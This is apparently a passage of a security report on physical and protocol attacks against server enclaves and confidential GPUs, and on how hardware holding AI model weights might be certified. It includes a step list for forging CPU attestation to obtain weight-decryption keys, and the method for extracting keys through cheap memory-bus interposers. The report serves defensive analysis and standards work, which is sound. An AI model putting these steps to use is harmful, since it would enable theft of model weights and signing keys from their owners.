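| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Records traffic | Records traffic |
| What the attacker obtains | Secrets from protected memory | The machine's attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and private keys of programs on both makes |

SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

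Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers had broken the same kind of protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including a start-up check for different memory addresses that point to the same location. The new interposer behaves normally during that check. When the attacker later flips a switch, it redirects the processor's requests to other locations, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy (The Hacker News, 2025).

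WireTap only observes memory traffic. Its interposer can be made from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended the method to DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, while WireTap and Battering RAM affected the third generation.

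In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer that hobbyists could assemble with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for capturing digital traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, in which they observed which memory addresses an enclave used.

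The TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Intel's enclaves require at least eight memory modules, and the equipment can observe only one channel of one module, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the target data on that channel. Anyone who owns or administers the server already has that control.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a secret

The processors encrypt memory with AES in a mode whose output depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. Someone observing the bus can see the repetition, even without being able to decrypt the data.

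Suppose a program writes a secret to one address, one bit at a time, and an observer records the ciphertexts A, B, B, A. The secret must be 0110 or 1001. If the observer knows any one of the bits, they can work out the others.

TEE.fail applies this to ECDSA signatures. Software often processes the secret nonce in small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table of precomputed values. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit nonce requires 64 choices. The researchers built a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to table entries and used it to identify each choice. Together the choices reveal the whole nonce, which is enough to compute the private key from the signature. The attack on Intel needed only one signing operation.

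On AMD's processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which protects it against timing attacks such as Minerva but not against attacks that exploit repeated ciphertexts.

Model weights are much harder to read with a dictionary. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for 32 four-bit weights, so a block has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A thief would do better to steal a key and use it to have the weights sent to them. Programs that compute with weights may still leak information about them in other ways. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights through ciphertext side channels.

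The remedy is to mix a number that changes with every write into the encryption. Intel's SGX for personal computers did this, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026). On servers, Intel dropped the changing number when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The processor has to store these numbers, and at eight bytes for every 64 bytes of data, a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes to hold them.

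### From a CPU key to the weights

Attestation on Intel's servers depends on a small enclave, supplied by Intel, that holds a *provisioning certification key*. This key is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports for any software on any computer, without using an enclave.

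A GPU signs its reports with a separate key, which TEE.fail does not touch. But the GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode. The owner of the weights relies on the CPU's report to know that the software talking to the GPU is the approved program in a real confidential virtual machine. An attacker with a stolen CPU key can therefore do the following:

1. Run an ordinary program that the attacker can inspect freely.
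2. Forge a CPU report stating that this program is the approved one.
3. Obtain a genuine report from a confidential GPU in some other computer.
4. Send both reports to the key broker, which finds nothing wrong with either.

The broker then encrypts the key to the weights for the program that requested it, and the attacker reads the key from ordinary memory. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the essential part of this attack using dstack, a toolkit for running programs in Intel's enclaves. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, while the interface to a language model ran without any protection.

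The interposer cannot read the GPU's own memory, because that memory is inside the H100's package and has no slot for an interposer. A smartcard laboratory would try to open the package rather than accept NVIDIA's claim that probing it is impractical. It would also measure the GPU's power consumption and emissions while the GPU multiplied by the weights.

### The manufacturers' responses

Intel said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason.

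A software update could not have removed the cause. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought it was unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Some existing features give partial protection. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which stops an attacker from observing the ciphertext through software. TEE.fail got around this by reading the memory bus. Intel's newer Xeons have a memory-integrity mode that, according to a statement quoted on Hacker News, gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. An integrity check can detect altered data, but not an interposer that only records it.

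The manufacturers treat the attacks as out of scope, so neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A buyer who checked a server only against that list would not learn that a $1,000 kit can extract its attestation key.

### A score for TEE.fail

The scores below are illustrative, not a laboratory's rating. The first two columns use the most likely values. The last two use the highest plausible values, which favour the processor.

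| Factor | Likely: identification | Likely: exploitation | Highest: identification | Highest: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Over four months: 6 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Experts in several fields: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
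| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **16** | **12** |

The likely score is 18, which means resistance to attackers of basic potential. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31.

The figure of more than a month is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the researchers had to build the interposer, work out how the processor spreads memory across the modules, and synchronise their recordings with the enclave. They also built on WireTap, and a laboratory could still count the effort of developing such a new type of attack.

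Repeating the attack could take much less than a day. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack". If a second attacker needed less than an hour, exploitation time would score zero and the total would fall to 15, too low for any rating.

Expertise is harder to score. Devising the attack clearly took an expert. ENISA reserves the next level up for unusual cases in which an attack needs experts in strictly different fields. A laboratory might accept that here, because the work combined electronics, reverse engineering and side-channel analysis. Repeating the attack only requires following instructions, so "proficient" is the natural rating. However, ENISA lets a laboratory require an expert if the instructions are complete but very difficult to carry out, and soldering an interposer for fast memory may qualify.

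ENISA's two criteria for rating equipment give different results here. Equipment under €10,000 normally counts as standard, but the guide also lists protocol analysers as specialised, and a logic analyser does a similar job. If the laboratory chose "specialised" and kept every other rating the same, the total would be 22.

Even with every doubtful entry at its highest value, the sum is 28, so the processor still fails AVA_VAN.5 by three points. If the attack had required a document available only under a non-disclosure agreement, another 2 points would bring the sum to 30, still one point short, but the published attack required no such document.

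A rating can quickly become outdated when attack equipment gets cheaper. At the old estimate of $170,000, the equipment would have counted as specialised in both phases. The fall to under $1,000 lowered the attack's rating by four points, even though the target hardware had not changed.

### One theft is enough

Under ENISA's master-key rule, exploitation adds no points because every server that runs a model holds the same weights. This lowers the score further, to the 11 points for identification. Even with the highest plausible values, the score would be 16, just enough for the lowest rating.

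How far the rule applies depends on what the laboratory evaluates. Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so a laboratory that evaluated only the processor would count both phases and arrive at a score of 18. A laboratory that evaluated the whole system, with the weights as the asset to protect, would arrive at the lower score, which is the one the owner of the weights should care about.

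TEE.fail includes a real case of a shared secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of about $57 million, protected its users' data with one master key stored in an SGX enclave on every participating machine. The researchers used the interposer to take one machine's private key and with it obtained the master key for the entire network, without forging an attestation report.

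A thief who wants to rob many bank customers has to repeat the attack on every card, and that effort is a large part of a bank's protection. The owner of model weights lacks this protection because one successful attack is enough to steal them, and revoking the stolen attestation key would not bring them back.

### The guarded building

The smartcard scoring table assumes that the attacker can work undisturbed, but most servers that run valuable models are in guarded data centres, so the comparison may seem unfair to servers.

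This objection is sound if the model's owner runs the site and accepts attestation only from its own machines. An intruder would have to get into the building, shut down a server to fit the interposer, change its operating system and keep the staff from investigating. The table for HSMs and other security boxes gives up to 9 points for this kind of difficulty. Adding 9 points to a card score does not produce a valid rating, but it shows roughly how much the building could matter. A score of 18 would become 27, still short of 31, and 28 would become 37. A guarded building could therefore raise the score past 31 if the other estimates were already generous.

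It gives less protection against a technician, who has a reason to open the server and can schedule the shutdown. Someone could also install an interposer in a new server while it is being delivered.

The objection fails if the operator is the adversary, as the customer could be in NVIDIA's on-premises design. The card table's assumptions then fit almost perfectly, because the guards work for the attacker. A rented data centre falls between these two cases. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, notes that the large cloud companies have very strong physical security, but says it is unclear whether governments could compel them to attack their own enclaves.

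The objection also fails if the key broker accepts any genuine processor, wherever it is. An attacker can then buy a second-hand server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to request weights intended for a guarded site. The attacker still needs a network route to the broker, but doesn't have to get past the site's guards. An ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is. "We don't know where the hardware is," said Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail.

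Owners can close this gap by accepting only processors on a list. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the certified one. A key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The check takes about five milliseconds.

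Intel has a similar mechanism, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD gives registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have, since TEE.fail, started to check location or to list approved processors.

These mechanisms show who vouches for a machine, but they can't detect an interposer inside it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers. The owner therefore has to trust the operator's guards and staff, even though the enclave was meant to remove the need to trust the operator.

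A list also doesn't protect against someone who steals an approved processor's key without entering the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. Using only software, the researchers ran their own code on the processor's security controller and extracted the root secret from which it derives its attestation keys. TEE.fail had not obtained AMD's attestation keys, which the processor does not keep in main memory. Since AMD derives each key from the root secret and the firmware version, someone with that secret could probably also sign as a fully patched machine.

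### Connections to the wrong machine

Even if the processor and its keys are sound, the owner may connect to the wrong machine. Browsers and servers normally set up encrypted connections with TLS, a protocol in which the server proves its identity with a certificate. Several protocols for enclaves replace the certificate with an attestation report. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that these protocols no longer check which server is at the other end, so the client learns only that some genuine enclave is running the right software.

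An attacker who controls part of the network can therefore divert the connection to any other enclave that runs the same software. If that enclave is in the attacker's workshop with an interposer on its memory, the key to the weights goes there while the owner believes it has gone to a guarded data centre. According to Sardar and colleagues, one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could break the security of every such connection. A list of approved processors would help too, provided the compromised machine is not on it.

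Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe a related flaw that remains even when the protocol prevents diversion. They analysed seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection during its setup, and none reliably stopped an attacker from passing off one machine's report as another's. The attacker first needs the server's temporary private key for the connection. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on Intel and AMD processors.

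A laboratory could spend its three months attacking the processor without noticing either flaw, because the processor works as specified and signs an accurate report. The mistake is in how the software at the other end interprets that report. The researchers found it with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, so they did not need a laboratory or a sample of the hardware.

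The fix is also a software change. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the two sides have set up the connection, and one supplier, Privasys, switched to this method in September 2026. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered two systems vulnerable, Contrast from Edgeless Systems and Meta's. In *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Damore identifies Meta's system as the one that processes private WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits had assessed that system a year earlier.

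## What could be certified in hardware that holds weights

A laboratory needs written requirements before it can evaluate a product. For AI accelerators, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to providing them. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, adds instructions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure sites and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

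### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The requirements apply to accelerators in the isolated part of the network that handles the weights directly.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keys | A dedicated secure element stores the keys for data encryption and attestation, out of the host's reach |
| Memory | The accelerator decides which memory the host can access, and the host cannot override it |
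| Links | The accelerator encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators |
| Code | The accelerator runs only signed firmware and programs, and a hostile host cannot combine approved operations to leak data |
| Tampering | Protection covers the compute cores and every other place where data is in plaintext |
| Acceptance | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them |

In the acceptance test, the buyer checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These checks show whether the security features work in normal use, but they do not require anyone to open a chip or measure its emissions. A company could therefore accept hardware whose tamper protection no one has ever attacked. The draft also recommends X-rays and material analysis of critical parts, but these are better at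 finding counterfeit or altered parts than weaknesses in a genuine design.

The draft requires network encryptors, the devices that protect traffic between sites, to have FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher, and each connection needs at least two in series from different suppliers. But it sets no FIPS level, EAL or AVA_VAN grade in its controls on accelerators' key storage, tamper protection and acceptance testing. Each company chooses its tamper protection after its own risk assessment, so two companies could both claim to follow the draft while using hardware of very different strength.

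A grade would set a minimum, but it could not show that an accelerator withstands the attackers the draft is meant to address. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Over two years, those experts would put in 8,000 times the three person-months a laboratory typically spends testing a new card chip.

### Three possible objects of evaluation

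A certificate could cover the root of trust inside an accelerator, the whole accelerator package including its memory, or a sealed server or rack.

| | Root of trust | Accelerator package | Sealed server or rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The keys stay secret and the attestation is genuine | Nobody can read weights from the cores, memory or links | Nobody can open the box and find weights or keys |
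| Feasible tests | The full range of smartcard attacks | Attacks on the links and isolation, and physical attacks on selected parts | Drilling, cutting and sensor bypass, and attacks on the software interface |
| What stays exposed | The weights, once the key is released | Weights in the CPU's memory, if they pass through it | Weights during an attack through software, or after a dishonest repair |
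| Use in composite evaluation | A base for the other two | Could build on a certified root of trust | Could build on both, but the laboratory must attack the assembled machine |

### The root of trust

This is the easiest of the three to certify because it is essentially a secure element built into a larger chip. Two published Protection Profiles cover such components, but they require very different amounts of testing.

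DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) was written by a working group including Google, Samsung, two laboratories and the US and British certification schemes. It covers a component that stores keys, uses them for the rest of the device and, optionally, signs attestation statements. It lists probing and fault injection as threats but requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis. The evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests those that seem practical. The profile gives an attack that needs an expert and an electron microscope as an example of one the evaluator need not test. The requirement to resist physical attack covers only extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages.

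The profile also assumes that the device's owner is not an attacker, that no attacker has long, unsupervised access, and that someone can revoke the credentials in a stolen device. The first two assumptions fail if a customer with the machine on its premises wants to steal the model, and revoking credentials does not make stolen weights unusable. A chip maker cannot volunteer for harder tests under the same profile, because the profile does not let developers add requirements, such as a higher vulnerability grade.

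Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023) is much more demanding. It covers a block with its own processor, memory and security sensors inside a larger chip. It requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and several other additions. The block must also meet the 2014 profile for card chips, so in effect it has to be as hard to attack as the chip in a bank card. BSI's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC)* (2023) lists the profile's own certificate as valid until December 2033.

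The first version of Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022) lists some makers of large processors as contributors, including Qualcomm, Samsung and Xilinx (which AMD had just bought), along with card-chip makers and laboratories. It does not list NVIDIA.

The evaluation excludes the rest of the chip. On a GPU, a certificate under this profile would cover the small area that holds the identity key, but not the cores that multiply the weights or the memory beside them. A developer can reuse the block in another chip if its interfaces, process technology and production sites stay the same. These conditions are reasonable because a block's leakage and sensitivity to faults depend on how it is made. But accelerator makers change processes often. NVIDIA did so between Blackwell and Rubin, so a certified block in Blackwell would have needed a new evaluation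 for Rubin.

The profile has optional packages that would suit accelerators. Two cover memory outside the block and require *freshness*, meaning an attacker must not be able to replace current data with an older valid copy, as the Battering RAM interposer did on server processors. Another package covers secure updates.

A third possible starting point is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing together. Outsiders can inspect its logic before anyone manufactures it, which is impossible with most card chips. But the same logic can leak information differently in each chip, so a laboratory would still have to attack every manufactured version, and a certificate for AMD's version would be weak evidence about NVIDIA's.

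A certified root of trust would have prevented some of the failures in server enclaves. TEE.fail could reach Intel's attestation key because the processor used it in ordinary memory, whereas an evaluator working to AVA_VAN.5 would expect the key to stay inside the protected block. But a certified block would not have stopped TEE.fail from extracting the private keys of programs running elsewhere on the processor. Similarly, the block would protect the decision to release the key to the weights, but it would not protect the weights after their release.

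### The accelerator package

A certificate for the whole package would address that gap, and some of the necessary features now exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a confidential mode on Blackwell that encrypts the link to the CPU and, in systems with several GPUs, the links between them. Hopper lacked encryption between GPUs. A laboratory could put interposers on these links and try to read the GPU's memory from a hostile host.

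Physical attacks on the chip itself are much harder to cover. An H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, while a card chip may measure only a few square millimetres. Suppose a laboratory scans for weak spots with a laser, moving it 10 micrometres at a time and firing ten pulses a second. One scan takes about 67 minutes on a 4-square-millimetre chip and more than nine days on the H100. If the laboratory has to repeat the scan with 50 different pulse timings, the work takes a little over two days on the card chip and more than 15 months on the H100.

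A sensible evaluator would start with the root of trust, the memory controllers and the circuits that enforce isolation. Concentrating on these areas makes the evaluation feasible, but the certificate then depends on having chosen the right ones. The GPU has to run without its normal cooler while the laboratory aims a laser or probe at it, which limits the load it can run during the test.

The most fundamental problem is that the compute cores handle the weights in plaintext, since masking them would require extra arithmetic that no buyer is likely to accept.

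A model's size gives some protection here. To copy a trillion weights within three years by measuring the cores' emissions, an attacker would have to recover more than 10,000 weights a second. Three years is the lower end of ENISA's general limit for practical attacks, so a laboratory could rule out slower methods by extrapolation. The laboratory would have to allow for an attacker who measures many accelerators at once or wants only part of the model. A key is only 32 bytes, so it needs much stronger protection against leakage than the weights do.

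Designers can also reduce the area that holds plaintext. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices that decrypts weights only as they enter the accelerator's on-chip memory, so the main memory and its wiring carry only ciphertext. *Tessera* also reports an attack on an unprotected NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for machines such as robots, that recovered every weight of three small models by reading main memory through an ordinary operating-system interface.

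A data-centre accelerator needs far more decryption capacity. One that reads memory at 8 terabytes a second would need 250 AES circuits, if each decrypts 16 bytes per tick of a 2-gigahertz clock. These would probably take up less than 1% of a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors, though they would also add power use and delay. Weights don't change while the model is running, so the chip could mix a single new number into the encryption each time it loads a model, instead of storing a separate counter for every small block of memory. Intermediate results do change, so they would still need counters or have to stay on the chip.

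The price of samples is a fairly small obstacle because the manufacturer would pay only the production cost and could supply chips with defects that don't affect the evaluation. At a retail price of, say, $30,000 per accelerator, twenty would cost $600,000, which could exceed the laboratory's fee.

The card table would understate the difficulty of an attack that destroys many accelerators, because it ignores the price of each device. An attack that uses up twenty devices in the identification phase earns 1 point for samples, whether each costs $2 or $30,000. On the table for security boxes, twenty functional devices earn 10 points.

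Time is a more serious obstacle. NVIDIA releases a new generation or a major revision about once a year, while evaluations take months to years. If a laboratory received the first chips in January 2027 and needed a year to evaluate them, and the server's evaluation took another six months, the server would be certified in July 2028, when the chip's successor would probably already be on sale. The certificate would still be useful, because data centres keep accelerators for several years, but a company that wants the newest hardware would have to buy it uncertified. The laboratory could save time by studying the design before the first chips exist.

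Firmware changes even faster. With a release every three months, a five-year certificate would span 20 versions but strictly cover only the first. A certified patching procedure would help with small corrections, but not much with an update that rewrites the code that isolates memory. A practical compromise would be to evaluate the unchangeable hardware and start-up code at AVA_VAN.5 once per generation, and give each firmware release a faster review.

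Chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuit would avoid several of these problems. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes inference chips of this kind from the company Taalas, which produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. There is no key to release or weight file to load, and the model never changes, so evaluators would be testing something as stable as a card chip. But anyone who buys the chip also has the weights. An attacker could strip and photograph its layers, as with a card, and may be able to read the weights from the pattern of the circuit. The factory would also have to protect the chip's layout, because it contains the model.

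### A sealed server or rack

A tamper-responding enclosure would make the accelerator's own physical strength less important, because an attacker would first have to get through the enclosure wall without triggering the tamper response. A laboratory could score attacks on the enclosure using the European table for security boxes. The developer could be a server manufacturer or an HSM company, which might be more willing than a GPU maker to show a laboratory its designs.

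The tests would also cost less than the price of a server suggests. A laboratory could test the mesh and sensors using enclosures that contain heaters instead of accelerators. It would need only one or two complete machines to check that the box erases real weights in time and that its software never outputs them. When a new generation of accelerators arrived, the manufacturer could keep the enclosure and ask the laboratory to reassess the cooling, the power supply and whatever had changed inside.

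The software interface would need as much attention as the physical enclosure. An enclosed server that accepts arbitrary programs from its operator could leak the weights through one of them. The certified HSM that Bédrune and Campana took over had this kind of weakness despite sound physical protection. A server that accepted only a few fixed inference commands would be much easier to evaluate, but researchers could not use it for most of their work.

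Such a box would be close to the HSM for weights that RAND proposed in 2024, and security specialists still want one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects by importance, with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, confidential computing fourth, and methods for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells such audits and disclosed that it could benefit from the recommendations. This conflict of interest has less bearing on the module's ranking, because Irregular does not sell one.

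### A sketch of a Protection Profile

No published profile covers hardware that holds a model's weights. The following sketch only illustrates what the core of one might contain.

| Element | Guarded site | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Plaintext weights; the keys that decrypt them; attestation keys; firmware and its version counter | The same |
| Attackers | Remote intruders, host administrators, and technicians with brief access | The same, plus an owner of the building with unlimited access |
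| Assumptions about the building | Two authorised people are present whenever someone opens a machine; the key broker accepts only listed machines at that site | None |
| Points for opportunity | Allowed, if the laboratory inspects the site | Zero |
| Minimum vulnerability grade | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.5 |

The two versions need separate certificates because a product could easily pass one and fail the other. Without them, a buyer who saw only "AVA_VAN.5" might take a machine certified for a guarded site and install it in a building the attacker owns.

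The profile would also need a rule for a secret that many devices share. It could adapt ENISA's master-key rule to weights as follows: *points for exploitation count only if the thief must break further devices to obtain a usable model.*

This rule would reward designers who split the model. In the original hypothetical attack on a card, devising the attack earned 15 points and repeating it in four days earned 10. If the attack worked equally well on an accelerator and one device yielded the whole model, the score would be 15. If the model were split across 14 accelerators, each receiving only the key to its own part, a technician would have to break 13 more after the first success, which would take 52 days at four days each.

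| | Whole model from one device | Model split across 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Devising the attack | 15 | 15 |
| Time to repeat it | 0 | 8 |
| Expertise | 0 | 2 |
| Samples | 0 | 2 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **15** | **31** |

The split system just reaches the threshold for AVA_VAN.5, although each accelerator is no stronger than before. But thirteen technicians working in parallel could finish the attack in four days, which would reduce the total to 27, below the threshold. The split also fails if any one component has access to all the weights, as the CPU's confidential virtual machine does in NVIDIA's current arrangement. The laboratory would also have to decide whether a few parts of the model are valuable by themselves.

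Whoever writes the profile would still have to set a time limit for practical attacks. Three years might be reasonable for a commercial model that newer ones soon overtake, but it would be too short for a model whose abilities remain dangerous.

### Who would require it

No buyer or law has yet made certification a condition for accelerators, as payment networks and governments have for card chips.

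The price of an evaluation deters a manufacturer less than the delay and having to show a laboratory its complete design. If an evaluation cost €1 million and the manufacturer sold a million accelerators, it would add €1 to the price of each. Even a €10 million evaluation would add only €10 to a product worth tens of thousands of euros. NVIDIA can also sell nearly everything it makes without a certificate, so an individual customer has little power to demand one.

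A few very large buyers could change this by acting together, as the payment networks did through EMVCo. The United States may soon have a suitable body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has set up a task force with six leading AI developers, and that the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If those developers agreed on one hardware profile, chip makers would have a strong reason to meet it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own accelerators and could submit them for certification without waiting for NVIDIA.

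Laws are beginning to create a more general demand. From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A developer could present a hardware certificate as part of its evidence of compliance. The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for AI computing platforms, including secure boot and restricted access (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*). These basic measures are useful, but a platform could have all of them and still be vulnerable to an interposer.

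The software that releases keys could enforce a purchasing rule automatically. The security company OPAQUE has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. A model's owner could require a valid certificate for approval. The idea is at an early stage, since OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

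International recognition would be difficult even among allies. Under the worldwide Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, countries generally accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2 or the grade in a jointly written profile, such as the one from DSC-iTC. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate from Germany would therefore not automatically be recognized at that grade in the United States.

Certification is harder between rival states. A Chinese company is unlikely to give its accelerator designs to a European laboratory, and the US government would hardly trust a Chinese laboratory's report on them. Yet some proposals for AI agreements depend on hardware that both sides trust. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding mechanisms to accelerators that check and enforce agreed rules on AI development. Their designs would be fully open source so that every party could audit them, and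 the mechanisms would have to resist tampering even by states.

An open design would earn none of the points that the card table gives for secrecy, so its physical defences would have to be stronger to reach 31 points. That is a reasonable trade-off if the alternative is hardware that one side cannot inspect. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory built it unchanged. Inspectors from both sides would need to visit the factory, or take random chips from shipments and compare their layers with the published layout.

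*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a quicker start. Researchers would examine whether a firmware update could make the processors already inside accelerators enforce such rules, and companies would open-source existing modules, such as the processor that manages NVIDIA's GPUs. This could work against an operator who attacks only through software. But an operator who wants to escape the rules physically possesses the chip, and new firmware cannot add a shield or a light sensor to it.

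Enforcement hardware also has to retain data while the power is off, such as how much computing someone has already done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests putting ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply to prevent fault attacks. Hardware that holds weights needs the same kind of memory for its firmware version counter, because an attacker who can reset the counter can reinstall an old version with a known flaw. A certified memory component could therefore be used in both kinds of hardware.

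### Faster and cheaper schemes

Several existing schemes take less time than a full Common Criteria evaluation.

| Scheme | What the reviewer examines | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PSA Certified | The root of trust in a connected device | At the higher levels |
| SESIP | Chips and software platforms for connected devices | Depends on the level |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware and its source code in data-centre equipment | Not the main purpose |
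| Private review | Whatever the client and reviewer agree | If agreed |

PSA Certified (2024) gives the laboratory a fixed amount of time, which makes the cost and schedule predictable and would suit a product with a yearly cycle. The scheme is aimed at connected devices that mainly face software attacks an attacker can repeat on many devices. A fixed limit is harder to justify for weights, since a thief has no deadline and needs to succeed only once.

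SESIP is a simplified security evaluation method based on the Common Criteria. It is now the European standard EN 17927, and Forestieri and Wallace (2026) describe it as widely adopted by leading semiconductor companies. Forestieri works for GlobalPlatform, which owns the method, and Wallace works for the testing company DEKRA, so their account is not independent. SESIP's main attraction for accelerators is that it offers ready-made profiles for classes of product and maps its results to other standards, so a chip maker might avoid a separate evaluation for each market.

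OCP S.A.F.E., a programme of the Open Compute Project, is the closest fit for accelerator firmware. A manufacturer pays an approved security company to review the code, and the company publishes a short signed report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash. A key broker could compare that hash with the one in an attestation report and refuse any unreviewed version. The manufacturer could get such a review for every important release and use a slower, more demanding certification for the hardware. Someone would still have to check that the new firmware uses the certified hardware correctly, because a mismatch of this kind probably caused the Athena card's failure.

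Private reviews can go further than any of these schemes. A government agency could examine an accelerator with secret methods and tell the manufacturer what to fix. As a precedent, the draft SL5 standard suggests that network encryptors certified by the National Security Agency may be preferable to FIPS Level 3 equipment if the government cooperates. But foreign customers could not check the result and might suspect the agency of concealing some flaws for its own use.

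Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues gave second place for cost-effectiveness to specifications for demanding attack exercises on AI systems and their infrastructure. Such an exercise can cover the building, the staff and the key broker, which a chip evaluation leaves out. Its results apply only to the site tested, at the time of the test, whereas a certificate applies to every copy of a product.

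### Guarded sites and bandwidth limits

An AI company that runs its own data centres may get more protection from guards and limits on outgoing data than from certified chips. It can put both of those measures in place within a few years, without waiting for an accelerator maker. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people in the most sensitive areas at all times, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit works even if an intruder has broken every enclave behind it, provided that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs.

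That condition holds for a small service. A token of ordinary text takes about 4 bytes, so a site that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 3.5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would need 289 days to send out a terabyte, or 29 days to send out a tenth of that, the amount RAND advises planning for. A public service that produces 10 million tokens a second could leak that smaller amount in 42 minutes. The company can reduce the flow by sending out only results, without the model's intermediate reasoning, but a popular service will always need a fast connection.

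A bandwidth limit also doesn't stop a technician from carrying out a memory module, and the guards have to be trustworthy. In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager accredits the site. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A company that relies on building security instead of certified chips therefore still needs an outsider to test that security.

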